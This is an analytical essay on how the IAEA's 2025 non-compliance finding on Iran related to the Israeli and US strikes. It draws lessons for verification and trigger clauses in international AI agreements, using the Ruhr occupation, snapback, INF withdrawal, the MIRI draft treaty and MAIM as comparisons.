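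The Jakarta Post (2025) reports that many of the findings concerned activities from decades earlier and had appeared in previous reports, but that the conclusions were more definitive. The agency concluded that three sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Some of the work had little use outside a bomb. In February and July 2003, for example, Iran tested small neutron sources driven by explosives, according to David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, quoted in The Jerusalem Post. A fourth site stored leftover material or contaminated equipment from 2009 until 2018, when these items disappeared.

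The agency also reported, in Iran's favour, that it had "no credible indications" that an undeclared programme of this kind was still going on. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls this point critical.

Iran's declared activities were alarming in a different way. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to about 4.5%, and a weapon normally needs about 90%. Iran was enriching to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and by the end of May it had enough of this material for nine weapons if enriched further. The agency could still measure this stockpile. But Iran had removed the agency's monitoring equipment, so the agency had already lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making (IAEA, *Verification and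 monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

### What the Board decided

Nineteen governments voted for the resolution and eleven abstained. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, according to Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the text, which has the same title as Grossi's report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Six of its paragraphs matter here:

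- Paragraph 3 contains the finding. Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate over undeclared material constitute "non-compliance".
- Paragraph 4 adds that inspectors cannot "verify that there has been no diversion" of uranium or other nuclear material to weapons.
- Paragraph 5 describes the resulting questions as within the competence of the UN Security Council.
- Paragraph 6 leaves the formal report to the Council for later.
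- Paragraph 11 supports a diplomatic solution, including the talks then under way between the United States and Iran.
- Paragraph 12 makes the resolution and Grossi's reports on the issue public.

The Board had therefore found that Iran withheld cooperation and explanations, not that it was building a weapon. The double negative in paragraph 4 is easy to misread, but it means only that inspectors could not rule out diversion. Alvira notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define "non-compliance", so people can wrongly take a finding of it as proof of a secret weapons programme.

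Several days into the war, Grossi said that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to move towards a nuclear weapon. A reader would not have learned this from the resolution, which repeats the report's conclusions about the old secret programme and the missing material but leaves out the conclusion that there were "no credible indications" of a current programme.

Iran made the opposite error. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna claims that the absence of any evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of Iran's programme. Inspectors cannot confirm that the programme is peaceful when they have not received answers to their questions, as Grossi had said.

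### The attack and the letters that justified it

Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its underground plant at Fordow. On 13 June, inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, probably the same site, according to Davenport (2025) in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Israel attacked that morning, and the visit never took place. Over the following days Israel bombed nuclear facilities, missile sites and military bases, and killed several commanders and at least ten nuclear scientists. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, two days before a ceasefire.

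Both governments explained their attacks in letters to the Security Council. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) contains a two-page letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar. Sa'ar mentioned the Board's finding in one sentence, accurately reporting that Iran was in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. His main argument was that "reliable intelligence" had shown Iran speeding up secret work on nuclear weapons. He also cited Iran's missiles, its allied armed groups and its threats to destroy Israel, and called the operation a last resort.

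The sentence's position in the letter helps Israel's case more than its content does. Sa'ar put the finding just after the intelligence about current weapons work, so a reader could easily suppose that inspectors had confirmed that intelligence. The inspectors had actually found a secret programme that ended about two decades earlier. But Sa'ar didn't claim in the letter that the Board had authorised an attack, and Israel's case for self-defence would be almost the same without the sentence.

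The American letter relies on the inspectors even less. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025) never mentions the IAEA. It defends the strikes as collective self-defence, meaning help for Israel, and as a response to failed talks and more than four decades of Iranian hostility. Iran's answer, which the United Nations (2025) published, accuses Washington of acting "under the false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence". Iran is also alleging a pretext here, but the pretext is the claimed threat rather than the inspections.

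These letters may understate how useful the finding was. On 12 June Israel said the world must respond "decisively" to Iran's non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just voted to condemn Iran, which may have made it harder for them to condemn Israel the next day. A government can benefit from a finding without using it as a legal argument.

### Did the vote cause the attack?

Israel could not have prepared an operation of this size overnight. It had destroyed nearly all of Iran's long-range Russian air defence systems in October 2024, and it reportedly had commandos and intelligence agents inside Iran when the bombing began. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to attack the nuclear programme for decades and had plans drawn up during an earlier term. After the attack began, he said he had ordered the programme's destruction in November 2024 and had first intended to strike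 in April 2025. If so, he gave the order about half a year before the Board's finding.

Another explanation for the timing of the attack is President Trump's two-month deadline for Iran to agree to a deal, which ran out on 12 June, the day of the vote. The day before, the State Department announced that it was withdrawing non-essential staff from the region, and Trump warned that Israel or the United States might strike if the talks failed. American officials were therefore preparing for trouble before the Board made its finding, but the vote's outcome was already predictable, so this evidence cannot separate the effect of the finding from that of the deadline.

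Israel could also have chosen its date with the vote in mind. In November, the Board had set a spring deadline for Grossi's report, so anyone following the agency would have expected a decision at the June meeting. On the available evidence, the finding may have influenced which week Israel attacked, but Israel would probably have attacked even if the Board had rejected the resolution.

The four signs of a pretext are mixed in Israel's case. The clearest is timing, because the order seems to have preceded the finding. Israel's claim of an active weapons programme went well beyond what the inspectors had found, but Israel attributed it to its own intelligence. That intelligence may have been wrong, since the US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel could still have sincerely feared a hostile government with enough highly enriched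 uranium for nine bombs.

The Board had just postponed its report to the Security Council to give diplomacy more time, and inspectors were about to visit the new plant. Israel attacked without waiting for either. Its defenders could reply that Russia and China would have vetoed any serious measure in the Council, and that Iran had used six years of patience to avoid answering questions.

Israel's aims had little to do with the breach. To remedy it, Iran would have had to explain the uranium particles, say where the missing material was and let inspectors take samples. Bombing could not achieve any of this and might bury the evidence. Killing scientists and destroying missiles makes sense only as an attempt to weaken Iran's military and nuclear capacity, which Israel said was its goal.

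Iran's word "pretext" therefore fits Israel's use of the finding better than Israel's whole case. The breach was real, but it probably did not drive the decision. Judging whether the threat of an Iranian bomb was also a pretext would require seeing secret Israeli intelligence and cabinet records. The finding was hardly a pretext for the United States, because the United States did not rely on it in its letter.

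### Iran's charge against Grossi

Iran blamed the head of the inspectorate personally. On 19 June its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, wrote to Grossi that he had "betrayed the non-proliferation regime". According to TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, Iran charged that Grossi had obscured the lack of proof in a biased report, that Western governments had used the report to write the resolution, and that Israel had used the resolution as a "final pretext". Iran said Grossi's statement that he had no proof had come "too late".

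Grossi rejected the charge, and the record supports him on the first step. The report of 31 May already included the "no credible indications" conclusion, and Grossi wrote a special assessment because the Board had ordered one.

Alvira's distinction between the agency's secretariat and its Board also helps Grossi. He and his staff in the secretariat make technical assessments of whether a country is meeting its obligations. The Board decides whether to call the result non-compliance, and she accepts that this decision can be political. She thinks Iran endangers the agency's credibility by blurring the two roles, and that it should have answered the outstanding questions instead of attacking the inspectors. Alvira used to work in the IAEA's safeguards department, so she may be inclined to defend it, but the division of work she describes is clear from the documents.

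Even so, the secretariat has some influence over how governments use its work. It decides how firmly to word old findings and which conclusions to put first, and it can correct a misleading summary. Baqaei was partly right about the delay, because Grossi could have said on 12 June, as plainly as he later did on television, that the finding was not evidence of a current weapons programme. Saying so would have done him little harm. It would not have stopped a government that had its aircraft ready, but other governments would have known sooner what the inspectors had and had not found.

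### How the attack ended the inspections

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June because of the danger. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. This chronology comes from a later IAEA report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran also accused the agency of giving Israel information about Iranian facilities and scientists, similar to what Iraq had feared from UNSCOM.

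In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran took no steps to carry it out. The Board passed another resolution on 20 November, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. It demanded access and information about the uranium. Iran then formally cancelled the Cairo agreement. Davenport reports that inspectors could return to undamaged sites such as Bushehr, but Iran gave no access to the bombed ones and no account of its stockpile.

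The most serious loss was knowledge of that stockpile. The agency's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and Grossi told the Associated Press that this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Newsday (2026). Before the attack, inspectors knew where the material was and could check that Iran had not moved it. Afterwards, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how much had survived or where all of it was. Most of the questions that led to the June 2025 finding were about small amounts of material from an old programme, whereas the main question after the attack was what had happened to enough uranium for several weapons.

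### The war of 2026 and its many reasons

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A month earlier, the IAEA (2026) had warned Iran in a letter that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, published by Al-Manar, the Lebanese channel of Iran's ally Hezbollah, claims that the attackers used unfounded IAEA warnings to justify both wars. There is little public evidence of this for the second war. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) again does not mention the IAEA.

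The letter gives other reasons: protecting American forces and allies, and keeping ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz. It accuses Iran of building missiles to shield its efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme, but cites no inspectors' evidence of rebuilding. Inspectors could hardly have supplied any, because the bombed sites were closed to them.

American officials gave more reasons in public, and some conflicted. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have retaliated against American bases. Trump said he believed Iran was going to attack first, but Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence of that. Trump also encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government, and his administration spoke of seizing Iran's oil and gas. On 2 April, Trump said he did not care about the enriched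 uranium because it was underground.

When a government keeps changing its reasons, it is fair to suspect that some of them did not drive the decision. But this suspicion has little to do with inspections, because by 2026 the United States had so many other justifications that it did not need the Board's finding.

### The referral of September 2026

The dispute returned to the Board while the war continued, and on 10 June 2026 the Board passed a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The resolution criticises Iran for failing to provide the information and access needed to verify material that inspectors had not seen for a year. It does not mention that Israel and the United States had bombed the sites at the start of that period.

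On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The governments that had drafted the 2025 resolution also proposed this one. They argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the agency's statute requires the Board to report any finding of non-compliance, and that the Board had repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran time. They said Iran had allowed no inspections in the agency's latest reporting period.

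The referral covered two complaints. Al-Monitor (2026) points out that the original finding predated the war and concerned the old uranium traces, while the newer standoff was over access. The bombing partly caused the second breach but could not have caused the first, and one of the governments proposing the referral had carried out some of the bombing.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible". In a second statement, published by the UK government (2026), the four governments replied that the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. But the fighting was also a danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and that Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

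Iran could have sent a written account of its uranium without letting anyone visit. Its refusal is hard to defend under the safeguards agreement, but it had an obvious military reason, since a list of storage sites would show an attacker where to strike. In the same week, Trump said that he might strike Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, because of activity there. Grossi then said publicly that inspectors still had no access to it and that satellite images showed new activity. Baqaei accused him of turning technical reports into "a link in a chain" that led to war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). Grossi's remarks were true and part of his job, but they would also have helped anyone arguing for a strike.

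The referral is unlikely to lead to action, because Russia and China can veto any new measure. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that both countries joined Iran in saying the referral had no legal basis. UN sanctions had in any case returned in 2025. The number of governments voting against Iran had risen from 19 to 23 since the first finding, which suggests that the attacks did not make Iran's refusal more acceptable to the Board. This is weak evidence, because some of the Board's members had changed.

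The two sides were no closer to agreement in November. In its report of 13 November, the agency cited Iran as saying that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The agency also expressed "increasing concern" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which inspectors were about to visit when Israel attacked and have still never seen. On 18 November Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards the inspectors' return. Iran, Russia and China demanded an end to the attacks and credible assurances that they would not happen again.

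### What an AI inspectorate could control

Suppose that Country B has given Country A until 12 June to shut down its largest data centres, and the political body of an AI agreement meets that day to consider the 800 missing chips. The inspectorate can decide what its report contains and how to explain it to the public, but it cannot move Country B's deadline or recall its aircraft.

Inspectors should put what they did not find next to what they found. For example, they could write, "Country A has not accounted for 800 chips. The inspectorate has no evidence of an undeclared training run." An agreement could require the political body to copy both sentences into any resolution. Under that rule, the Board's omission in June 2025 would have been a violation. "We do not know whether Country A has used these chips for training" is also better than "we cannot verify that it has not", because fewer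 people would misread it.

The head of the inspectorate should explain the finding's limits publicly within the hour, rather than in an interview after the bombing has started. The full report should come out at the same time as the resolution, as it did for Iran, so that journalists can compare the two. If the inspectorate has no access to a site because of an attack there, it should state that in the finding. Otherwise the attacker can blame the lack of access on the inspected country alone.

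Publication dates are harder to get right. With a fixed calendar, Country B can plan an attack around the next report months in advance. If the inspectorate chooses each date, every choice will look political, and governments will press it to hurry or delay. A fixed calendar is probably less risky, because Country B can also prepare an attack without waiting for a report.

An agreement should also settle beforehand what happens to inspections after an attack. Grossi had to negotiate this in Cairo more than two months after the ceasefire, with a government that no longer trusted him. For AI, the rules could give Country A a fixed time to submit a new chip inventory and let inspectors start with undamaged sites. The rules would also need to keep Country B from learning where the surviving chips are, and to set an end date so that Country A could not use one strike as an excuse to keep inspectors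 out for years.

Even under good rules, inspectors would recover less information than in a nuclear case. Inspectors who return to a bombed data centre can count broken chips and look for signs that someone removed the rest, but they cannot count copies of a model. A trained model fits on a few storage drives, which are easier to move without leaving traces than 440.9 kilograms of uranium.

The inspectorate also has no power over governments that stay outside the agreement. Israel has never joined the NPT and accepts none of the inspections that the treaty requires of Iran, yet it could cite the Board's finding as freely as any member. A country that refused to let anyone count its own chips could likewise cite a report on Country A.

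## How treaty clauses can license one party to act alone

In January 1923 France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, because Germany had delivered too little timber and coal. They claimed that a clause in a treaty Germany had signed allowed this, whereas Israel had no such clause to cite when it bombed Iran in 2025. The clause they cited was a trigger clause, which imposes sanctions or permits other measures after a stated event or complaint. Such a clause lets a government claim to be carrying out an agreement while other parties to it object.

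### Telegraph poles and the Ruhr

The Treaty of Versailles, which settled the First World War with Germany, made Germany pay for war damage, partly in goods. A Reparation Commission of the victorious governments kept the accounts. The US State Department's *Annex II (1 to 23)*, an annotated text of the Commission's rules, sets out how a missed delivery could lead to a penalty. Under paragraph 17, the Commission had to notify the governments of a German default and could recommend a response. Under paragraph 18, after a "voluntary default", the governments could use "economic and financial prohibitions and reprisals" and "such other measures as the respective Governments may determine to be necessary". Germany agreed in advance not to regard these measures as acts of war.

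In October 1922 France complained that Germany was behind on its timber deliveries. By mid-December Germany had delivered 35,000 of 55,000 cubic metres of sawn wood and 65,000 of 200,000 telegraph poles. On 26 December the Commission agreed unanimously that Germany had not completed the orders. Britain voted against calling this a default but was outvoted. Its delegate, John Bradbury, compared the timber to the Trojan horse. The United States might have changed the balance of votes, but it had not ratified the treaty and sent only an unofficial observer.

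The Commission also ruled that day that "default" in paragraph 17 meant the same as "voluntary default" in paragraph 18, so any default it reported would allow penalties. On 9 January 1923 it found another default, this time on coal, again over British opposition. The troops entered the Ruhr two days later.

France read paragraph 18 as permission for each government to act separately, since the "respective Governments" would decide what was necessary. It also took "such other measures" to include an occupation. Germany's promise not to regard the measures as acts of war supported this reading, because few people would consider a tariff an act of war. France could also cite March 1921, when Britain joined it in occupying Düsseldorf and two nearby river ports during an earlier dispute over reparations.

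Germany replied that general words at the end of a list of economic measures covered only other economic measures. In August 1923 the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Curzon, told France that Britain's highest legal authorities agreed with Germany. Article 430 of the treaty also supports this reading. As Keynes had noted in *A revision of the treaty*, it separately allowed the Allies to reoccupy areas they had evacuated if Germany failed to meet its obligations. The Ruhr was not one of those areas, and the article suggests that the drafters authorised occupation explicitly where they intended it. The Commission had also advised in 1920, after the first coal default, that the powers concerned should agree on any measures.

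The treaty's wording better supports the French reading of who could act and the German reading of what actions were allowed. Curzon offered to submit the question to an international court, but France refused.

The timber shortfall was real, but it was probably not the main reason for the occupation. Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, had threatened in April 1922 to act alone if Germany did not pay, months before France complained about the timber. The Commission had also announced a milder remedy in March 1922, extra cash payments if Germany obstructed deliveries, and it reminded the governments of this in its December decision. France could answer that Germany was already asking to postpone its payments, so demanding more cash would have achieved little. Historians still disagree about whether Poincaré mainly wanted the money or a weaker Germany.

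The Ruhr occupation yielded about 928 million gold marks in seizures and cash, while ordinary reparation payments practically stopped. In August 1924 the governments changed the rules so that any member of the Commission who took part in a majority vote on a default could appeal within eight days to three independent arbitrators, chaired by an American. The governments would impose sanctions only for a "flagrant failure" to carry out the new payment plan. Nobody occupied the Ruhr over reparations again, but the plan also brought Germany easier payments and a foreign loan, so the new procedure may explain little of this.

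### How one veto could restore sanctions

The Security Council used a more precise trigger clause in resolution 2231, which it adopted in July 2015 to endorse a nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore reversed the question, so that the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Diplomats call this "snapback", and it works in four steps:

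1. A participant in the deal complains to a joint commission of all the participants. The commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board have up to 35 days in total to resolve the issue, unless the participants agree on more time.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, a participant that believes it amounts to "significant non-performance" can notify the Security Council.
3. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
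4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return automatically when the 30 days end.

A permanent member of the Council that took part in the deal could therefore complain and then veto the resolution to keep sanctions lifted. The United States, Britain and France could each do this alone. They did not need an IAEA finding, because the resolution required only that the complaining state believe there was a serious breach. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, and Iran reserved the right to stop meeting its own commitments if the sanctions came back.

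The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. On 14 August 2020 the UN Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran. Six days later the United States notified the Council of Iran's breaches to start the 30-day clock for restoring the earlier UN sanctions, including the embargo.

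American lawyers argued that Security Council resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant in the Iran nuclear deal and had never been amended. Britain, France and Germany answered that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American notice to restore UN sanctions, and the Council's president declined to act on it. In September 2020 the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

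Iran was breaching the agreement in 2020, with a stockpile of enriched uranium about ten times the limit. But the United States gave notice so soon after the vote on the embargo that the notice looks like another way to get what the Council had just refused. The United States had also stopped keeping the agreement it wanted to enforce.

Britain, France and Germany used the same clause on 28 August 2025. They had never left the deal, and Iran's stockpile was by then more than forty times the limit. They offered to postpone snapback if Iran returned to negotiations, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow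 six more months, and the sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.

Russia and China called the European notice invalid. They argued that the three governments had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and could not enforce the deal after breaking their own promises to Iran. The Europeans had opened the procedure in January 2020, but years of talks had left it unfinished. The second objection has some merit, because in 2023 the Europeans kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's breaches. Their complaint was still much better founded than the American one. In 2020 the Council's president did not accept that there was anything to vote on in the American complaint, whereas most members took part in the 2025 vote.

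The Europeans' right to use snapback would have ended on 18 October 2025, so they had to use it before then or lose it. An expiry date is normally a safeguard, but this one gave even governments that would have preferred to keep negotiating a reason not to wait.

Snapback in 2025 differed in one respect from the unilateral action Britain and the United States took in Iraq. The Council had authorised the return of sanctions ten years earlier and had specified exactly what would return, whereas it had not authorised the use of force in Iraq. But by agreeing to snapback in 2015, the Council had given up its chance to judge the particular breach, and Russia and China found that they could not reverse that decision.

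### Leaving a treaty because the other side cheated

The United States cited Russian cheating when it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Either side could leave with six months' notice, without anyone else's agreement, if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

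In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the American case rested on national intelligence. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because looking at a missile's container does not reveal its range.

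In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. America's NATO allies supported the finding. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the US military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

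The speed of the test shows that the United States had been preparing for the treaty's end. The Pentagon had started research on such a missile in late 2017, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested it in flight. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave, he also cited China as a second reason, since it had never joined the treaty and was building large numbers of missiles in the banned range.

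The breach was therefore probably real, and five years of complaints had failed to end it. But even if Russia had fixed the 9M729 violation, the United States would still have wanted missiles to match China's. Trump mentioned China openly, so the Russian breach was the more convenient of two real reasons rather than a false one. It was also easier to use under the treaty, which required a withdrawing party to cite events related to the treaty's subject. Russia afterwards promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so, but it dropped this promise in August 2025.

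Countries could be more tempted to withdraw from a treaty on AI training than they were from missile treaties. A missile programme takes years, but a country with working data centres can begin a previously forbidden training run on the day its obligations end. It could also prepare the code and data during the notice period without running anything that inspectors would detect.

### A draft that permits "protective actions"

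Some proposals for AI agreements contain trigger clauses that go further than snapback. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research organisation that believes artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of more than 16 high-end chips would have to stay in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement.

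Article XII authorises any party to take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target need not have joined the agreement. The measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

The draft permits a protective action only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits. It must not use the action as a pretext for conquest, regime change, taking resources or wider military aims. Other parties promise not to treat a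 measured action as provocative or retaliate against it, much as Germany promised in 1919. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can respond to an abuse, for example by calling for sanctions or requiring the offender to give up AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues were clearly thinking about abuse, but nobody has to certify that the evidence is credible before a state acts on it. The acting state would judge its credibility for itself, as the United States claimed the right to judge Iraq's breaches under the revival argument. Both the American and Chinese governments would receive anything the inspectorate learned, unfiltered, and each could add its own secret intelligence. The evidence could easily be ambiguous. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier verification work warns that indirect methods of monitoring chips are hard to make reliable against a determined cheater.

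An attack would also need less agreement than an inspection. The Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The accuser could then argue that it had tried the procedure and that only force remained. If the accused did agree, the process would move quickly. The accused would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Scher and colleagues hope that parties will wait for this process, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

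Country A's 800 missing chips would matter much more under these rules. They would need about ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only 36 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. If they were all in one unmonitored building, they would also be about fifty times the limit on the number of chips. Country B would still need evidence that Country A was aiming at superintelligence, and an inventory can't show that. But a country that already distrusted its rival might take the hidden chips as proof of that aim.

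The ban on pretexts covers regime change and conquest but does not mention commercial advantage. If Country B bombed only Country A's largest data centres and then stopped, it could satisfy nearly every condition while crippling its main competitor in AI.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran among the past actions that Article XII builds on, but the Security Council authorised neither, so these precedents do not help the draft's case. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter places members' Charter duties above their obligations under other treaties. Article XII could therefore make an attack politically easier without making it lawful.

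Supporters of a clause allowing one party to use force against a violator argue that states would threaten force anyway, and that stating the threat openly would deter cheating and let the treaty set limits on force. This is a fair argument for writing down the limits but a weaker one for granting permission, because the parties could agree never to use force for conquest or regime change without also agreeing that one of them may bomb another's data centres.

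### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. States would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. They would start with covert operations and could escalate to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

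The case against slow procedures starts from what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, argues that a country only a few months ahead could then leap to superintelligence and quickly develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. No rival could rely on a promise that the winner would use this power peacefully, and a formal finding of breach would come too late to help. The full snapback procedure takes up to 65 days. That would be fast enough to stop Country A's declared cluster, which needs 96 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but too slow to stop 800 hidden chips from reaching MIRI's lower threshold.

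Several critics doubt the threat would work. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called it "unilateral and coercive". They pointed out that a country loses its AI project whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well continue. One of them argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were only months apart.

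The more important criticism, as far as pretexts are concerned, is about evidence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's three proponents admit. Rehman and colleagues warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack without any doctrine. But if governments had already accepted sabotage as justified self-defence, one that wanted to attack for other reasons could claim to be defending itself.

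Another critic, David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years. Their answer weakens the case for skipping procedures, because on that timeline there would usually be time for a five-day explanation and a one-day wait for inspectors before any sabotage. If Abecassis is right, even a state prepared to attack immediately might be too late.

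They also defend leaving the line between tolerable and intolerable AI work partly vague, just as nuclear powers stay vague about which attacks they would answer with nuclear weapons. Vagueness may deter a rival from testing the limit, but it also lets the attacker decide afterwards that the rival had crossed the limit. A limit on recursion, in which AI systems choose the experiments in AI research, is especially hard to check from outside, because the chips may look equally busy when people choose them.

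Hendrycks and Khoja would also see evidence of hostile intent in a rival that protected its AI projects against sabotage while refusing transparency and negotiations. But a country could have good reasons to do both. It might fear thieves or terrorists, or fear, as Iraq did, that inspectors' information would reach people planning an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects could resist hackers and other saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

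MAIM includes measures to reduce these risks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their limits, agree on steps of escalation and develop verification over time. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade reluctant states to accept inspections. That may work between equals, but a weaker state would be accepting inspections under threat of attack, with little reason to believe that cooperating would remove the threat.

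### Limiting the triggers

The clauses differ most in what a government has to do before it acts:

| Clause | Who judges the breach | What must happen first | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, paragraph 18 | Reparation Commission, by majority | Notice of default | None until 1924 |
| Resolution 2231 | Complaining participant | Dispute procedure, then 30 days in the Council | None |
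| 1987 missile treaty, on withdrawal | Departing party | Six months' notice | None |
| MIRI draft, Article XII | Acting party | Milder measures, except in emergencies | None |

The MIRI draft allows the most violent response and has the most flexible conditions. Part of the remedy is to escalate responses in stages and tie each one to the evidence. Article VII of the draft already contains a milder measure, which requires operators to switch off chips when inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. If Country A could not account for its 800 chips, the agreement could first require more frequent counts at its other sites, and then a pause at the sites where records were missing. Other countries could stop selling it chips if it refused. All of these measures can be reversed if someone finds the chips in a warehouse. Snapback had no such stages, since a participant had to restore all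 the old sanctions or none.

A rich state may accept small penalties in order to cheat, especially if it could gain superintelligence by doing so. The agreement therefore needs severe economic measures at the top of its scale of penalties, but it does not need to license force. A state facing an actual or imminent attack would keep its right to self-defence under the UN Charter regardless of what an AI treaty says.

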